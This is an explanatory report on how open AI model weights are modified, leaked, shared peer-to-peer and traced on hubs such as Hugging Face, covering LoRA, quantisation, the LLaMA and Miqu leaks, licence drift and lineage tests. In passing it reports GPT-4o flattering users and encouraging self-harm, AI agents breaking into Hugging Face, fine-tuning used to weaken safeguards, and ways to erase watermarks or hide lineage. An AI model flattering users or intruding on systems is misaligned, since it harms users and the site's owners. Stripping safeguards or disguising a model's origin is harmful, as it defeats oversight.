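# The exchange of AI model weights between private owners: risks, tracking and governance

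## What model weights are and how they pass between owners

The AI models behind chatbots and image generators consist mainly of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then determine what the model outputs for a given input. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish them so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. Models with published weights are called open-weight models. Companies, research groups and hobbyists copy these models, change them and pass the changed versions on, mostly through websites called model hubs, of which Hugging Face is the best known. Generally, nobody has to check what a changed model does before its new owner passes it on.

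"Open-weight" and "open source" mean different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data. Someone who downloads the weights therefore usually has a working model but cannot reconstruct how it was trained. Some developers also attach licence conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models.

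### The weight file

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. It then multiplies these lists by large grids of weights, called matrices, in one layer after another, to produce a score for every token that could come next. The weight file holds the matrices. A small configuration file describes how they fit together, and freely available software reads both files and does the multiplication. With present methods, nobody can tell everything a model will do from its weights alone, so people mostly have to run it to find out.

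The size of the file depends on the number of weights. In August 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion weights. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a model of this size takes up 54 GB. Downloading it over a home connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 72 minutes. The copy is exact, so it works as well as the original, and the person who shared it still has theirs.

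Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A 27-billion-weight model presumably costs much less to develop, but still far more than it costs to copy, which is why people who could never train such a model can own one.

### Four ways to change a model

Anyone who holds a model's weights can alter them. The result is called a derivative, and the model it started from is its base model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* sorts derivatives into fine-tuned models, adapters, merges and quantised copies. OpenCSG, another hub, uses the same four categories in its *Model Tree*.

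**Fine-tuning** is further training on new data. Software runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A law office might use a few thousand contracts, and a language community might use its own texts. Full fine-tuning produces a file as large as the original, in which any of the weights may have changed. It needs much more powerful hardware than running the model, because the computer must also hold the quantities it uses to adjust each weight. Google warns users of its open-weight Gemma models that the memory requirements are "drastically higher".

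**Adapters** avoid most of that expense. The common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a matrix W of the base model untouched and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it when the model runs:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the owner chooses a rank of 16. Then B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. The product BA is as large as W, so every entry of W can change, but only in patterns that 131,072 numbers can describe. The share is smaller for larger matrices. One of the standard blocks in Qwen3.8-27B uses matrices of 5,120 by 17,408, and a rank-16 adapter for one of these holds 0.4% as many numbers as the matrix itself. Even at 0.8% for every matrix, an adapter for the whole 54 GB model would take up only about 0.4 GB.

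Such a file does nothing on its own. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a guide for people who publish models, says they should state the exact base model and revision that the adapter belongs to, since its numbers are meaningful only as corrections to those particular weights. An owner can also compute W + BA once and save the result as a full-size model. The guide calls this a "merged model", which is easy to confuse with the next kind.

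**Merges** combine the weights of several models. In the simplest version, the owner averages two fine-tuned descendants of the same base model, number by number, perhaps giving one parent more influence. This takes little or no training and no training data, but the average of two good models may not be good, and a trait present in both parents may not survive. A merge has two or more parents, each of which may itself be a merge, so its lineage (the models it descends from) branches like a family tree.

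**Quantised copies** store the weights at lower precision. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantising means rounding each weight to one of a few levels. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025) compares this to saving an image with fewer colours. At 4 bits each, 27 billion weights take up 13.5 GB. Yvinec and Culliton give 14.1 GB for Google's Gemma 3 27B, probably because practical formats also store some scaling factors. The quantised model fits on one Nvidia RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card with 24 GB of memory, while the 54 GB original would not.

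The card also has to hold the conversation, which leaves less spare memory than the model's size suggests. The University of Virginia's *GPU Memory Requirements* lists 17.6 GB for the same model at 4 bits with a context of 4,000 tokens, 27.4 GB with 32,000 and 61 GB with 128,000. So a hobbyist with one card can hold an ordinary chat with the model, but cannot give it a long book to read without further memory savings. Rounding also lowers the model's quality somewhat. Google simulated low precision during training, which reduced this loss by 54% on one measure of how well the model predicts text.

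Models of this size are now capable enough for serious use. On SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real software projects, Qwen reports a score of 61.7 for Qwen3.8-27B and 53.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Qwen's model scores lower, at 30.8 against 40.0. These comparisons deserve some caution because they are the developer's own, and the first compares Qwen's measurement with a score Anthropic had published. The Qwen scores are also for the model as released, and a 4-bit copy may do worse.

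Quantising is the most modest of the four changes, because the owner wants the model to behave as before, but it still makes copies harder to trace. A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file, shows whether two files are identical. Rounding the weights changes the hash, and the new hash doesn't show which model the file came from. The other changes have the same effect, and owners combine them. For example, one person fine-tunes a model, another merges the result with a third party's model, and somebody else publishes the merged model in 4 bits.

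### The people in the chain

Four other parties can come between the company that trains a model and the person who types a question into it. One person may play several of the six roles, and any of the middle four may be missing.

| Role | What they do | What they can see of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Trains the base model and publishes its weights | Download counts, and derivatives whose makers declare the connection |
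| Modifier | Fine-tunes the model, adds an adapter or merges it with others | The base model's files and whatever its developer wrote about them; rarely the training data |
| Redistributor | Repackages other people's models, often as quantised copies | The file and its description, but not how the modifier made it |
| Hub | Hosts files, descriptions and accounts | Uploads and downloads on its own site, but nothing that happens after a download |
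| Application builder | Puts a model into a product | The description, the results of their own tests, and their own customers |
| User | Uses the product, or runs the model directly | Often only the product, and not always which model is inside |

Apart from the weights, most of what passes along this chain is in the model card, the description that an uploader publishes with a model. Hugging Face provides a field where the uploader can name the base model, or several for a merge, and the site uses these entries to link a derivative to its parents. The quality of this information depends on the uploader. In its *LLM Course documentation*, the company tells publishers that model cards are optional and that they may leave sections out. Staff sometimes fill the gaps. In *Add base_model*, staff member julien-c proposed the missing entry for a model published by bartowski, a well-known redistributor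 of quantised copies, and bartowski accepted it.

A careful uploader can use the model card to tell the next owner how a model was changed. The maker of *gemma4-31b-qat-text-only*, a version of a Google model without the parts that process images and sound, explains what is missing and warns that the file is not identical to Google's own quantised release. The two performed about equally on one task in the maker's tests, but "no equivalence is claimed". A reader who wants more assurance has to test the file. Model cards are also as easy to copy as weight files, so a familiar card does not prove that the weights are the ones it was written for.

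In *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, Stalnaker (2025) noted that little was known about these connections, even though much software already depended on shared models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, in several countries. Each round gives one more person the opportunity to introduce a harmful behaviour and makes it harder to determine who is responsible for the harm. Closed models can also have several contributors, but usually one company coordinates them and knows who they are.

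### Downloaded and hosted models

The same model can reach people by either route. Alibaba Cloud offered Qwen3.6-27B, the predecessor of the model above, on a chat website and as a download from two hubs, and announced an API, an interface that lets other companies' programs send requests. The route affects the developer's ability to monitor, recall and update the model afterwards.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can ask customers who they are, monitor use for signs of misuse and close accounts that break its rules, as Casper and colleagues describe. It can also add filters that block dangerous requests or answers. When someone downloads the model and runs their own copy, the developer sees none of the requests, and the person running it can leave the filters out. For many owners, this privacy is a reason to download. Bengio and colleagues count the ability to keep sensitive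 data on one's own devices among the benefits of open weights. A clinic that processes patient records, for example, may not want the developer to see its requests.

Closed and open-weight models differ most in whether their developer can recall them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have withdrawn its own files, but every existing copy would have kept working. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from the hubs is still a significant barrier to many casual malicious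 users, although a determined person can look for a copy saved or uploaded elsewhere.

A company that hosts a model can fix it for all its customers at once, whether or not they notice. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version and link to it from the old model's page on Hugging Face, but each owner decides whether to switch. Applications built on the old weights keep the old flaws until somebody replaces the weights. But nobody can change or discontinue a downloaded model without its owner's knowledge, which matters to a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment a year later.

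Some cases fall in between. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API, and researchers have used such services to weaken a model's safeguards. The company still holds the weights, though, and can shut down the altered version. Someone other than the developer may also host a model. Featherless (*Qwen3.8-27B*, 2026) serves Qwen's model in an 8-bit version with a context of about 32,000 tokens, while the original accepts 262,144. Such a host can monitor its customers and replace the model, but Qwen can do neither with that copy.

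Much therefore depends on the case, and three questions help to distinguish cases. The first is how the model spreads. If the file sits on one hub, the host has options that it loses once thousands of people have stored copies at home. The second is what anyone can know about the model, including where it came from, what its previous owners did to it and how it behaves. The third is who can still act, which could be the developer, the hub, a later owner, a court or nobody.

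## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and peer-to-peer copying since

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered researchers the weights of LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta promised access "on a case-by-case basis" to people in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories, under a noncommercial licence. Meta argued that few researchers had the resources to train and run large models, and that this held back work on faults such as bias and toxic output. Researchers generally need a model's weights to study how it works, so a chatbot on Meta's own servers would have helped them less.

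The restriction lasted about a week. On 3 March, someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous web forum, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent is a small file that lets people download a much larger one from each other's computers. This one covered the entire package, as the education company DeepLearning.AI reports in *Runaway LLaMA*. At 16 bits per weight, the four models total about 236 GB, which takes a little over five hours to download at 100 megabits per second.

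Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the LLaMA leak as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the company's release of the model as a balance between responsibility and openness.

### Meta's takedown requests

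Meta could still act against copies hosted on websites. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero announced that Meta had requested the removal of a Space, a page where visitors can try a model, and invited both sides to comment publicly. Vice quoted an almost identical notice posted by Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, but attributed it to GitHub, a site for sharing program code. Judging by the wording, that notice probably came from Hugging Face as well.

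On 20 March a contractor sent GitHub Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which named one repository (a project's collection of files). The contractor added that most of the repository's forks (copies made by other users) also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. The contractor had reviewed only a sample of the forks, so GitHub may have removed some that contained nothing of Meta's.

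A single email got 403 repositories taken down, but the torrent had no central host that Meta could ask to remove it. To stop the torrent, Meta would have had to find everyone who held a copy and persuade or sue each of them. Its legal position was also untested, since courts had not settled whether copyright protects weights, which a computer sets automatically during training.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

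The smaller LLaMA models were small enough to run on ordinary computers, so the leak mattered to far more people. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in March 2023 that a free program, llama.cpp, let people run the 7-billion-weight model on a laptop. At 4 bits per weight, that model takes up 3.5 GB.

Derivatives followed within weeks. Researchers at Stanford University made Alpaca by fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers generated with a closed OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. A 2023 encyclopedia article preserved at iiab.live describes Alpaca's capabilities as comparable to those of text-davinci-003. Stanford said the examples cost less than $500 and the training, which took three hours on eight data-centre processors, less than $100. By Meta's figures, the original training of the 7-billion-weight model took 82,432 processor-hours, about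 3,400 times Stanford's 24.

A group of American universities led by Berkeley released Vicuna at the end of March. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight model on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, and reported a training cost of around $300. That figure excludes the conversations, which OpenAI and its users had already produced at little cost to the group. Both projects were cheap because others had paid for the expensive parts, including Meta's training run.

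Neither the Stanford project nor Vicuna depended on the leak, since universities could apply to Meta for access. But the leak affected who could use the results. Stanford initially published its examples and code while it asked Meta about releasing the weights. The Vicuna group published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, so users needed the original to reconstruct the model. This would have left Meta in control of who could run Vicuna, but the leak had already made the original available to anyone.

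### The senators' letter and Meta's answer

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of a U.S. Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whether it was tracking where the model went. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering access through an API or a restricted environment instead. They requested answers by 15 June.

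The senators accepted much of the case for openness. They wrote that outside researchers can find and fix vulnerabilities, and that a few large companies might otherwise dominate the field. Their main objection was that a company can update a centralised model when people abuse it, while an open one stays available to criminals. They also reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note asking for money while pretending to be someone's son, and that LLaMA wrote it. They were comparing a finished product with a research model that Meta had not trained to refuse such requests, but LLaMA could still help a fraudster.

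Three months after the leak, the senators had little evidence of actual harm from LLaMA. They cited people automating their conversations on the dating app Tinder, and they cited Alpaca, whose public demonstration Stanford had withdrawn after it gave false and troubling answers. The headline they cited for the withdrawal also mentioned rising costs. The more serious abuses in the letter involved other models, including the closed ChatGPT. Nobody could monitor what people did with private copies of LLaMA, so the shortage of evidence doesn't show that it was harmless.

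VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach". It also reported experts' complaints that the letter threatened open-source AI. Meta does not appear to have published a written reply to the questions, but its actions made its position clearer. About a week after the letter, VentureBeat covered reports that Meta was preparing a commercially usable version, and on 18 July Meta released Llama 2, which businesses could download and build into products under certain conditions.

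### Miqu and the marking of copies

In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan and attracted attention for its performance. The Decoder reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, then the strongest open-weight model from the French company Mistral, in most early community tests, and that only GPT-4 did better in one benchmark. Users suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, or that an employee or customer had leaked it without permission. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantised copy of an old model. Mistral had built that model on Meta's Llama 2, so the file had passed through at least three organisations before it became public.

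Mensch reacted more mildly than Meta had. He appears to have commented on the model's Hugging Face page that the uploader "might consider attribution", without demanding that anyone take it down.

He also said that the copy carried a watermark, but did not explain how it worked or whether it had helped to identify the customer. In general, a supplier can mark copies by making small changes to the weights, different for each recipient, and recording who received which version. When a copy surfaces, the supplier can read the mark and look up the recipient. A 14-bit mark is enough to distinguish 16,384 recipients, and a large model has billions of weights in which to hide it.

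A mark unique to each recipient's copy gives the supplier evidence for a contract dispute, and recipients who know about it have a reason to guard the file. That may be valuable to a company with a dozen early customers. But the mark identifies only the account that received the copy, not whether an employee leaked it or an intruder stole it. Once the file is public, every further copy carries the same mark, so the supplier can't use it to trace who passed the model on afterwards or who is using it. Later owners may also erase the mark by quantising the model, or weaken it by merging the model with others. A supplier can design a mark to withstand such changes, but can't be sure that it will survive all of them.

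Marking the weights would have helped Meta even less. Meta could perhaps have traced the first leak of LLaMA to one approved applicant, but people would have kept sharing the weights by torrent.

### How a peer-to-peer network distributes a file

In a peer-to-peer network, the computers that download a file also supply it to others. The LLaMA leaker used BitTorrent, the best-known system of this kind. The publisher's software cuts the file into pieces of equal size and computes a hash of each one. The torrent contains the list of these hashes, or a way to obtain it, rather than the model itself. A 54 GB model cut into pieces of about 4 MB has roughly 13,000 hashes of 20 bytes each, so the list is about 260 KB.

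A new downloader's software finds other computers (peers) that hold parts of the file and requests different pieces from several of them at once. It computes the hash of each piece it receives, discards any piece whose hash does not match the list, and starts sharing the rest. Downloaders do not have to trust the peers, because a peer that sends altered data only wastes some of their time.

Popular files benefit most from this arrangement. If 1,000 people download a 54 GB model from a website, the site must send 54 TB. On a peer-to-peer network, the publisher ideally sends each piece once, and the downloaders pass the pieces to one another. But unpopular files may disappear. If no computer on the network still holds a piece, nobody new can complete the file.

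Some newer systems replace the list of hashes with a tree, as described in *Content Addressing*, part of the documentation for Iroh, which is software for direct transfers between computers. The BLAKE3 hash function splits the file into small chunks, hashes each one, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single 32-byte root hash remains, which identifies the whole file. With chunks of 1,024 bytes, a 54 GB model has about 53 million chunks and the tree is 26 levels deep. A receiver who knows the root can therefore check any chunk as it arrives using 26 other hashes, without waiting for the rest of the file.

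A matching hash is very strong evidence that a copy is identical to the file that was hashed. The older version of BitTorrent is a minor exception because it relies on the SHA-1 hash function. In 2017 researchers constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest publisher could in principle prepare two versions of a piece with the same hash. No known method lets a stranger forge a match for someone else's existing file.

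An owner can't tell from a matching hash how a model will behave. If the publisher has planted a fault in the weights, every peer receives the fault and every hash still matches. The owner also needs to get the hash from a reliable source, because a stranger who supplies both the file and the hash can make them match for any file.

### Peer-to-peer projects in 2026

Developers have also used BitTorrent for their own releases. Mistral published Mixtral through a torrent link in December 2023, and Elon Musk's xAI did the same with Grok-1 in March 2024. The newer projects would distribute models in general this way. Most of the public information about them is their own claims or brief, unsourced summaries, so it is better evidence of what they intend than of how many people use them.

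Llama.garden packages models from Hugging Face as torrents. According to Daily News' *Llama.garden Introduces BitTorrent and Web Seeds for Decentralized LLM Distribution*, an unsigned summary, each torrent is tied to a specific revision of the files on Hugging Face. This makes tampering in transit detectable but doesn't protect against a revision that was already faulty. Downloaders can also draw on Hugging Face's servers, which act as a peer that is always online. This makes downloads faster at first, but the project still depends partly on the company. If Hugging Face removed a model, its torrent would work only as long as users kept sharing it.

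Daily News' *Torrenting emerges as a legal, decentralized alternative for downloading AI models* calls a second project, Hugging Bay, "a verified registry for model weight torrents". It is unclear what "verified" means here. It may mean only that the files match a known release, or it may also cover the uploader's identity or the model's behaviour, which are much harder to check.

Noema Atlas goes furthest of the three. It uses Iroh's software to move weights directly between users' machines, and turns to Hugging Face or another site only if no peer has the file, as AI-Radar reports. Its developers had in mind a government that restricts access to certain weights, for instance those of Chinese models. Two of its reported features would affect control after release:

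- Weights that a user fetches from a public source are shared again by default. Downloads that were private or required approval stay on the user's machine unless the user decides otherwise.
- Users can import a model that Hugging Face has removed and put it back into circulation, either through a private link or on the open network. They have to state a licence, but the software leaves it to them to judge whether they may share the model.

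Sharing by default keeps files available, and BitTorrent users have long been used to it. But it also turns people who only wanted to run a model into distributors of it, perhaps without their noticing. If the model later proves dangerous, or its uploader had no right to publish it, they may still be sharing copies. Re-importing could also help or harm, by restoring a model that a researcher needs to repeat an experiment or one that a hub removed for good reason. People bring back removed models even without special software. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users re-uploaded models that the hub Civitai had banned.

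People have ordinary reasons to want such a network. Large files are expensive to host and slow to download from a busy server, and some users want an archive that outlasts any one company. The Daily News summary of a similar proposal lists both reasons and the practical difficulties: somebody has to keep sharing each file, track its versions and make it findable. At least one project would move the catalogue itself, including the model cards and comments, onto a peer-to-peer network. A hub can currently hide a model from casual users by deleting its page, but no single company could do so if the catalogue were peer-to-peer.

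Daily News also argues that sharing open models in this way is legal because their licences permit it. This is true of many models, but LLaMA's licence in 2023 did not permit it. Neither the torrent format nor a matching hash shows the user the licence terms.

So far these networks seem to be small. No reliable figures exist for the 2026 projects, but an earlier one gives some indication. LlamaTor, begun in September 2023 to share models over BitTorrent, had 60 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub by June 2026, and its code had not changed since January 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. Stars are a poor measure of downloads, but Hugging Face operates on a far larger scale. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from the site between June 2020 and August 2025, an average of about 35 million a month. For now, a decision by Hugging Face affects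 far more people than anything that happens on these networks.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face and private archives

This dependence became a public worry in 2026. In early September Nvidia, which makes most of the processors used for AI, announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Investing News Network (2026) reported that the hub had 3 million models and 18 million developers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would remain open to the whole industry and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. He also promised to strengthen its security, after OpenAI's agents had broken into it in July. Nvidia was already the site's largest contributor of open models, with more than 500. The makers of llama.cpp had joined Hugging Face earlier in the year, so the purchase presumably gives Nvidia both a popular program for running models at home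 and the site where people find them.

Some users responded by urging others to keep private copies, and Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* collects several of these appeals. In August the technology blogger Tim Cadenbach had suggested that Nvidia might gradually favour its own products in search results, and in September the publication Popular AI advised developers to save the models they rely on. In November a blogger known as Da7em predicted that Hugging Face would shut down if Huang lost his job. Nvidia's board had just announced an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang, but it expressed confidence in him. Da7em offered no evidence that a change of chief executive would close the site.

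Delangue replied, "We're not going anywhere!" Other sceptics pointed out that Nvidia profits from open models because people buy its hardware to run them. Qazinform mentions only one removal, of a modified version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. Hugging Face took it down for violating its content policy, and the publication that reported the case stressed that nothing linked the decision to Nvidia. There is therefore little evidence for the prediction of a shutdown. Cadenbach's worry is harder to dismiss, since an owner could change how a site ranks models without breaking any of Huang's promises.

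The advice to keep copies is sensible in any case, and it is cheap to follow because a 4 TB disk could hold almost 300 models the size of Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits. Da7em recommended saving such compressed versions, even of models too large for the owner's present computer. But nobody can recover the original weights from a 4-bit copy, so an archive of these files preserves only derivatives, often made by redistributors.

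Private collectors will also tend to save the same few famous models. Da7em's list included Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which would probably survive the loss of any one hub. Most of the other 3 million models are less well known, and Hugging Face may hold the only public copy of many of them and of whatever the uploader wrote about where the model came from.

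## The Hugging Face catalogue: what can be known about millions of modified models

Hugging Face gives every public model its own page, and researchers can collect the information on those pages automatically. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises a company study from August, reports that the number of models grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026. That is an increase of roughly 2,400 a day. In September, programs that identified themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn figures. That count includes datasets and Spaces as well as models.

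Most of these models have few users. The AI Wire puts the share of models downloaded fewer than 200 times at 85.6%, while 99.2% of downloads go to just 1.5% of the repositories. In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported that only about half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads. The site added far too few models between the two reports to explain the difference, so the company probably used two different counting methods.

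Download counts are also a poor guide to the number of people who use a model, because automated systems download the same small models repeatedly. One of these, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports only about 40% more downloads for its whole sample over five years, so it must have used yet another method.

### The descendants of Qwen

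Alibaba's Qwen models have more recorded derivatives than any other company's. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March 2026. The August figure, quoted by Constellation Research, was 151,448, or 2.6 times the total for Meta's models. Google's models had 82,506. The August study put Qwen's growth at 180 to 210 derivatives a day. At that rate the total would have passed 170,000 by the end of November, and the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports more than 170,000.

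Other counts of the same family are much higher. Hugging Face's March total rises to over 200,000 if it includes every model that uploaders tagged "Qwen". In August, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives in a statement to Fortune (2026). The company may have included models on other hubs or used a looser definition. These numbers are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what each count treats as a derivative.

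Alibaba makes very few of the derivatives itself. According to The AI Wire, Qwen had published 54 of the 28,531 versions of its models on the site in GGUF, a file format that people use to run models, usually quantised ones, on their own computers. The rest came from redistributors, whose copies can also become base models. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised copies and versions prepared for fine-tuning, was the third-largest source of derivatives in the August study. If someone fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model and names only that copy as the base, a count of Qwen's direct children will miss the new model.

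### Family trees from declared parents

All these counts depend on what uploaders declare, and many declare nothing. In an undated snapshot of librarian-bots' *Base model explorer*, a tool for looking up a model's descendants, 334,360 models (37.6%) had a declared base model and 554,623 did not. The snapshot covers fewer than 900,000 models, so it is well out of date, and the share may have risen or fallen since. Some of the models with no declared base were trained from scratch, so they are not derivatives.

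Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these declarations to map all 1.86 million models then on the site. They collected each model's structured information, such as its licence, language, task and base model, and then downloaded the model cards one at a time. Wherever an uploader had named a base model, they linked parent to child and recorded whether the child was a fine-tuned model, an adapter, a merge or a quantised copy.

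One of their trees starts from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's model has 18 children, 5 of them fine-tuned models and 13 quantised copies. Only two of the children have children of their own, and one of those two has far more descendants than the other. Both are fine-tuned models, which is typical. People rarely build on quantised copies or adapters, so most long lines of descent run through fine-tuned models. Some lines on the site are nearly 40 generations long.

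The map is built from declared relationships, so it leaves out any that nobody declared. Companies that release a model in several sizes usually publish each size as a separate base model, so Laufer and colleagues treat Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B as unrelated families. Merges don't fit into a tree because they have several parents. The researchers left merges out when they compared related models, and kept only the first-listed parent when they measured the size and depth of the trees.

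For that comparison they turned each model's structured information into a list of numbers, one for each term that might appear in it. A term counts for more if few other models have it. They then measured how closely two lists v and w point in the same direction:

similarity = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The result is 1 for two models with the same terms in the same proportions, and 0 for two with no terms in common. As expected, models from the same family were much more alike than models paired at random. But siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent) were on average more like each other than like their parent.

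If changes were random, a child model would resemble its parent more than it resembled its siblings. Suppose each child has an 85% chance of copying a trait from its parent and otherwise picks something unusual. Two siblings match only if both copied the trait, which happens 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% of the time, or if both happened to make the same change. For siblings to be more alike than parent and child, they must often change in the same way.

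Laufer and colleagues compare this pattern to living populations that adapt to a common environment. Much of it could instead come from how model pages are written. People who fine-tune models often use the same few programs, which fill in some of the page automatically, whereas a large company writes the parent model's page by hand. The researchers also compared only the descriptions, without examining the weights or running the models, and two siblings with identical tags can behave very differently.

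### Licences and model cards along the chain

A child model should generally keep its parent's licence, or at least not loosen it. Laufer and colleagues found that the child had a different licence in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, or about 48,000 cases. They counted the changes in each direction between every pair of common licences, then looked for the order in which the most changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. In the best order, 84% of changes did. Google's Gemma licence and several of Meta's Llama licences come near the beginning of this order, and most of the licences at the end let people use the work commercially and change it freely.

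The order is not an exact ranking by strictness. For instance, the Llama 3.3 licence comes after the very permissive MIT licence. But many of the individual changes clearly loosen the terms. The Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it forbids certain uses, including pornography. Uploaders most often replace it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such provisions. Others replace a Creative Commons licence that bans commercial use with MIT, which allows it.

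An uploader can't give away rights that the parent model's owner kept. A company that reads only the last licence label in the chain may therefore build a product on a model whose original terms forbid it. Some of the licence changes could be harmless. An adapter contains none of the base model's weights, so its maker may intend the label to cover only the new weights, and a few of the original developers may have given permission privately. Laufer and colleagues suggest that uploaders want openness more than they fear legal action. Carelessness would produce much the same pattern, because somebody who picks a familiar licence without reading the parent's terms will usually pick Apache 2.0 or MIT.

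Model cards also deteriorate as models are modified. About two thirds of the 1.86 million models had a card, with a median length of 238 words. When both parent and child had one, the child's was on average about half as long, some 5,000 characters shorter. About 30% of derivatives had cards with the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Almost all of these were fine-tuned models and adapters, presumably because the software used to make them also writes the card.

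A short card matters little for a quantised copy, because its maker can refer readers to the parent's card. It matters more for a fine-tuned model, because the parent's developer could not have described the new training data or its effects. Laufer and colleagues also found that models in family trees almost always have a card, but this does not show that derivatives in general do. Uploaders declare the base model in the card, so a derivative without a card will tend to be missing from the trees.

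The declared languages also narrow, from the many that base models tend to list to one or a few for their descendants, most often English. The person who fine-tuned a derivative may simply have worked in English and tested nothing else, so a buyer cannot assume from the shorter list that the model no longer works in the other languages. It could still answer in them, well or badly, without anyone having checked since the base model's release.

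### Inferring a parent from weights or outputs

If an uploader names no parent, or the wrong one, other people can look for traces of the parent in the model. The simplest trace is a similar set of weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two models that different teams trained from scratch have very different weights, even if the teams used the same data. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly by comparison. If two models have the same shape and most of their weights are nearly equal, one almost certainly descends from the other, or both from a common ancestor.

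*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2025) used this to reconstruct whole families of models. The method measures the distance between the weights of every two models in a collection. Distance alone doesn't show which of two models is the parent, so the method also counts weights with extreme values, which tend to become more common during the original training and less common during fine-tuning. An algorithm then uses both measurements to find the best-fitting tree that connects all the models. The paper tested the method on families of image-recognition models made for the purpose, and on small real families that included Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. It reports that the method could reconstruct complex trees. But these collections were tiny compared with Hugging Face, and a method that assigns each model one parent can't represent a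 merge correctly.

Someone can also disguise a model's relationship to its parent. Each layer of a model computes thousands of intermediate values, called hidden units. If these units are reordered and the matrices before and after them are rearranged to match, the model's outputs stay the same, but a number-by-number comparison with the parent no longer shows any resemblance.

Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and Liang turned the same fact into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). Random starting weights make every order of the hidden units equally likely. So if somebody trained model A independently of model B, A should resemble B no more closely than a copy of A with its units shuffled does. The tester makes T shuffled copies, counts the number k that are at least as similar to B as the original A is, and computes

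p = (k + 1) / (T + 1)

A low p means that independently trained models would rarely resemble each other this closely by chance. If none of 99 shuffled copies is as close to the other model as the original is, p is 1%. This holds whatever data the two models were trained on, which makes the method useful because two independent models trained on the same data may well behave alike.

The researchers applied tests of this kind to 21 open-weight models, which make 210 pairs, and correctly identified all the related pairs. The tests still worked when one of the models had gone through extensive further training. They fail if someone deliberately reorders the units, so the researchers designed another test that first matches the units of the two models and then compares them. This test also works after some changes of architecture. For example, it identified the parts of the 8-billion-weight version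 of Llama 3.1 that Meta had reused in a smaller Llama 3.2 model. It does not give exact probabilities, although its results behaved like probabilities in the experiments.

Neither test detects a model trained from scratch to imitate another model's answers, because its weights are independent even if most of its behaviour comes from the original.

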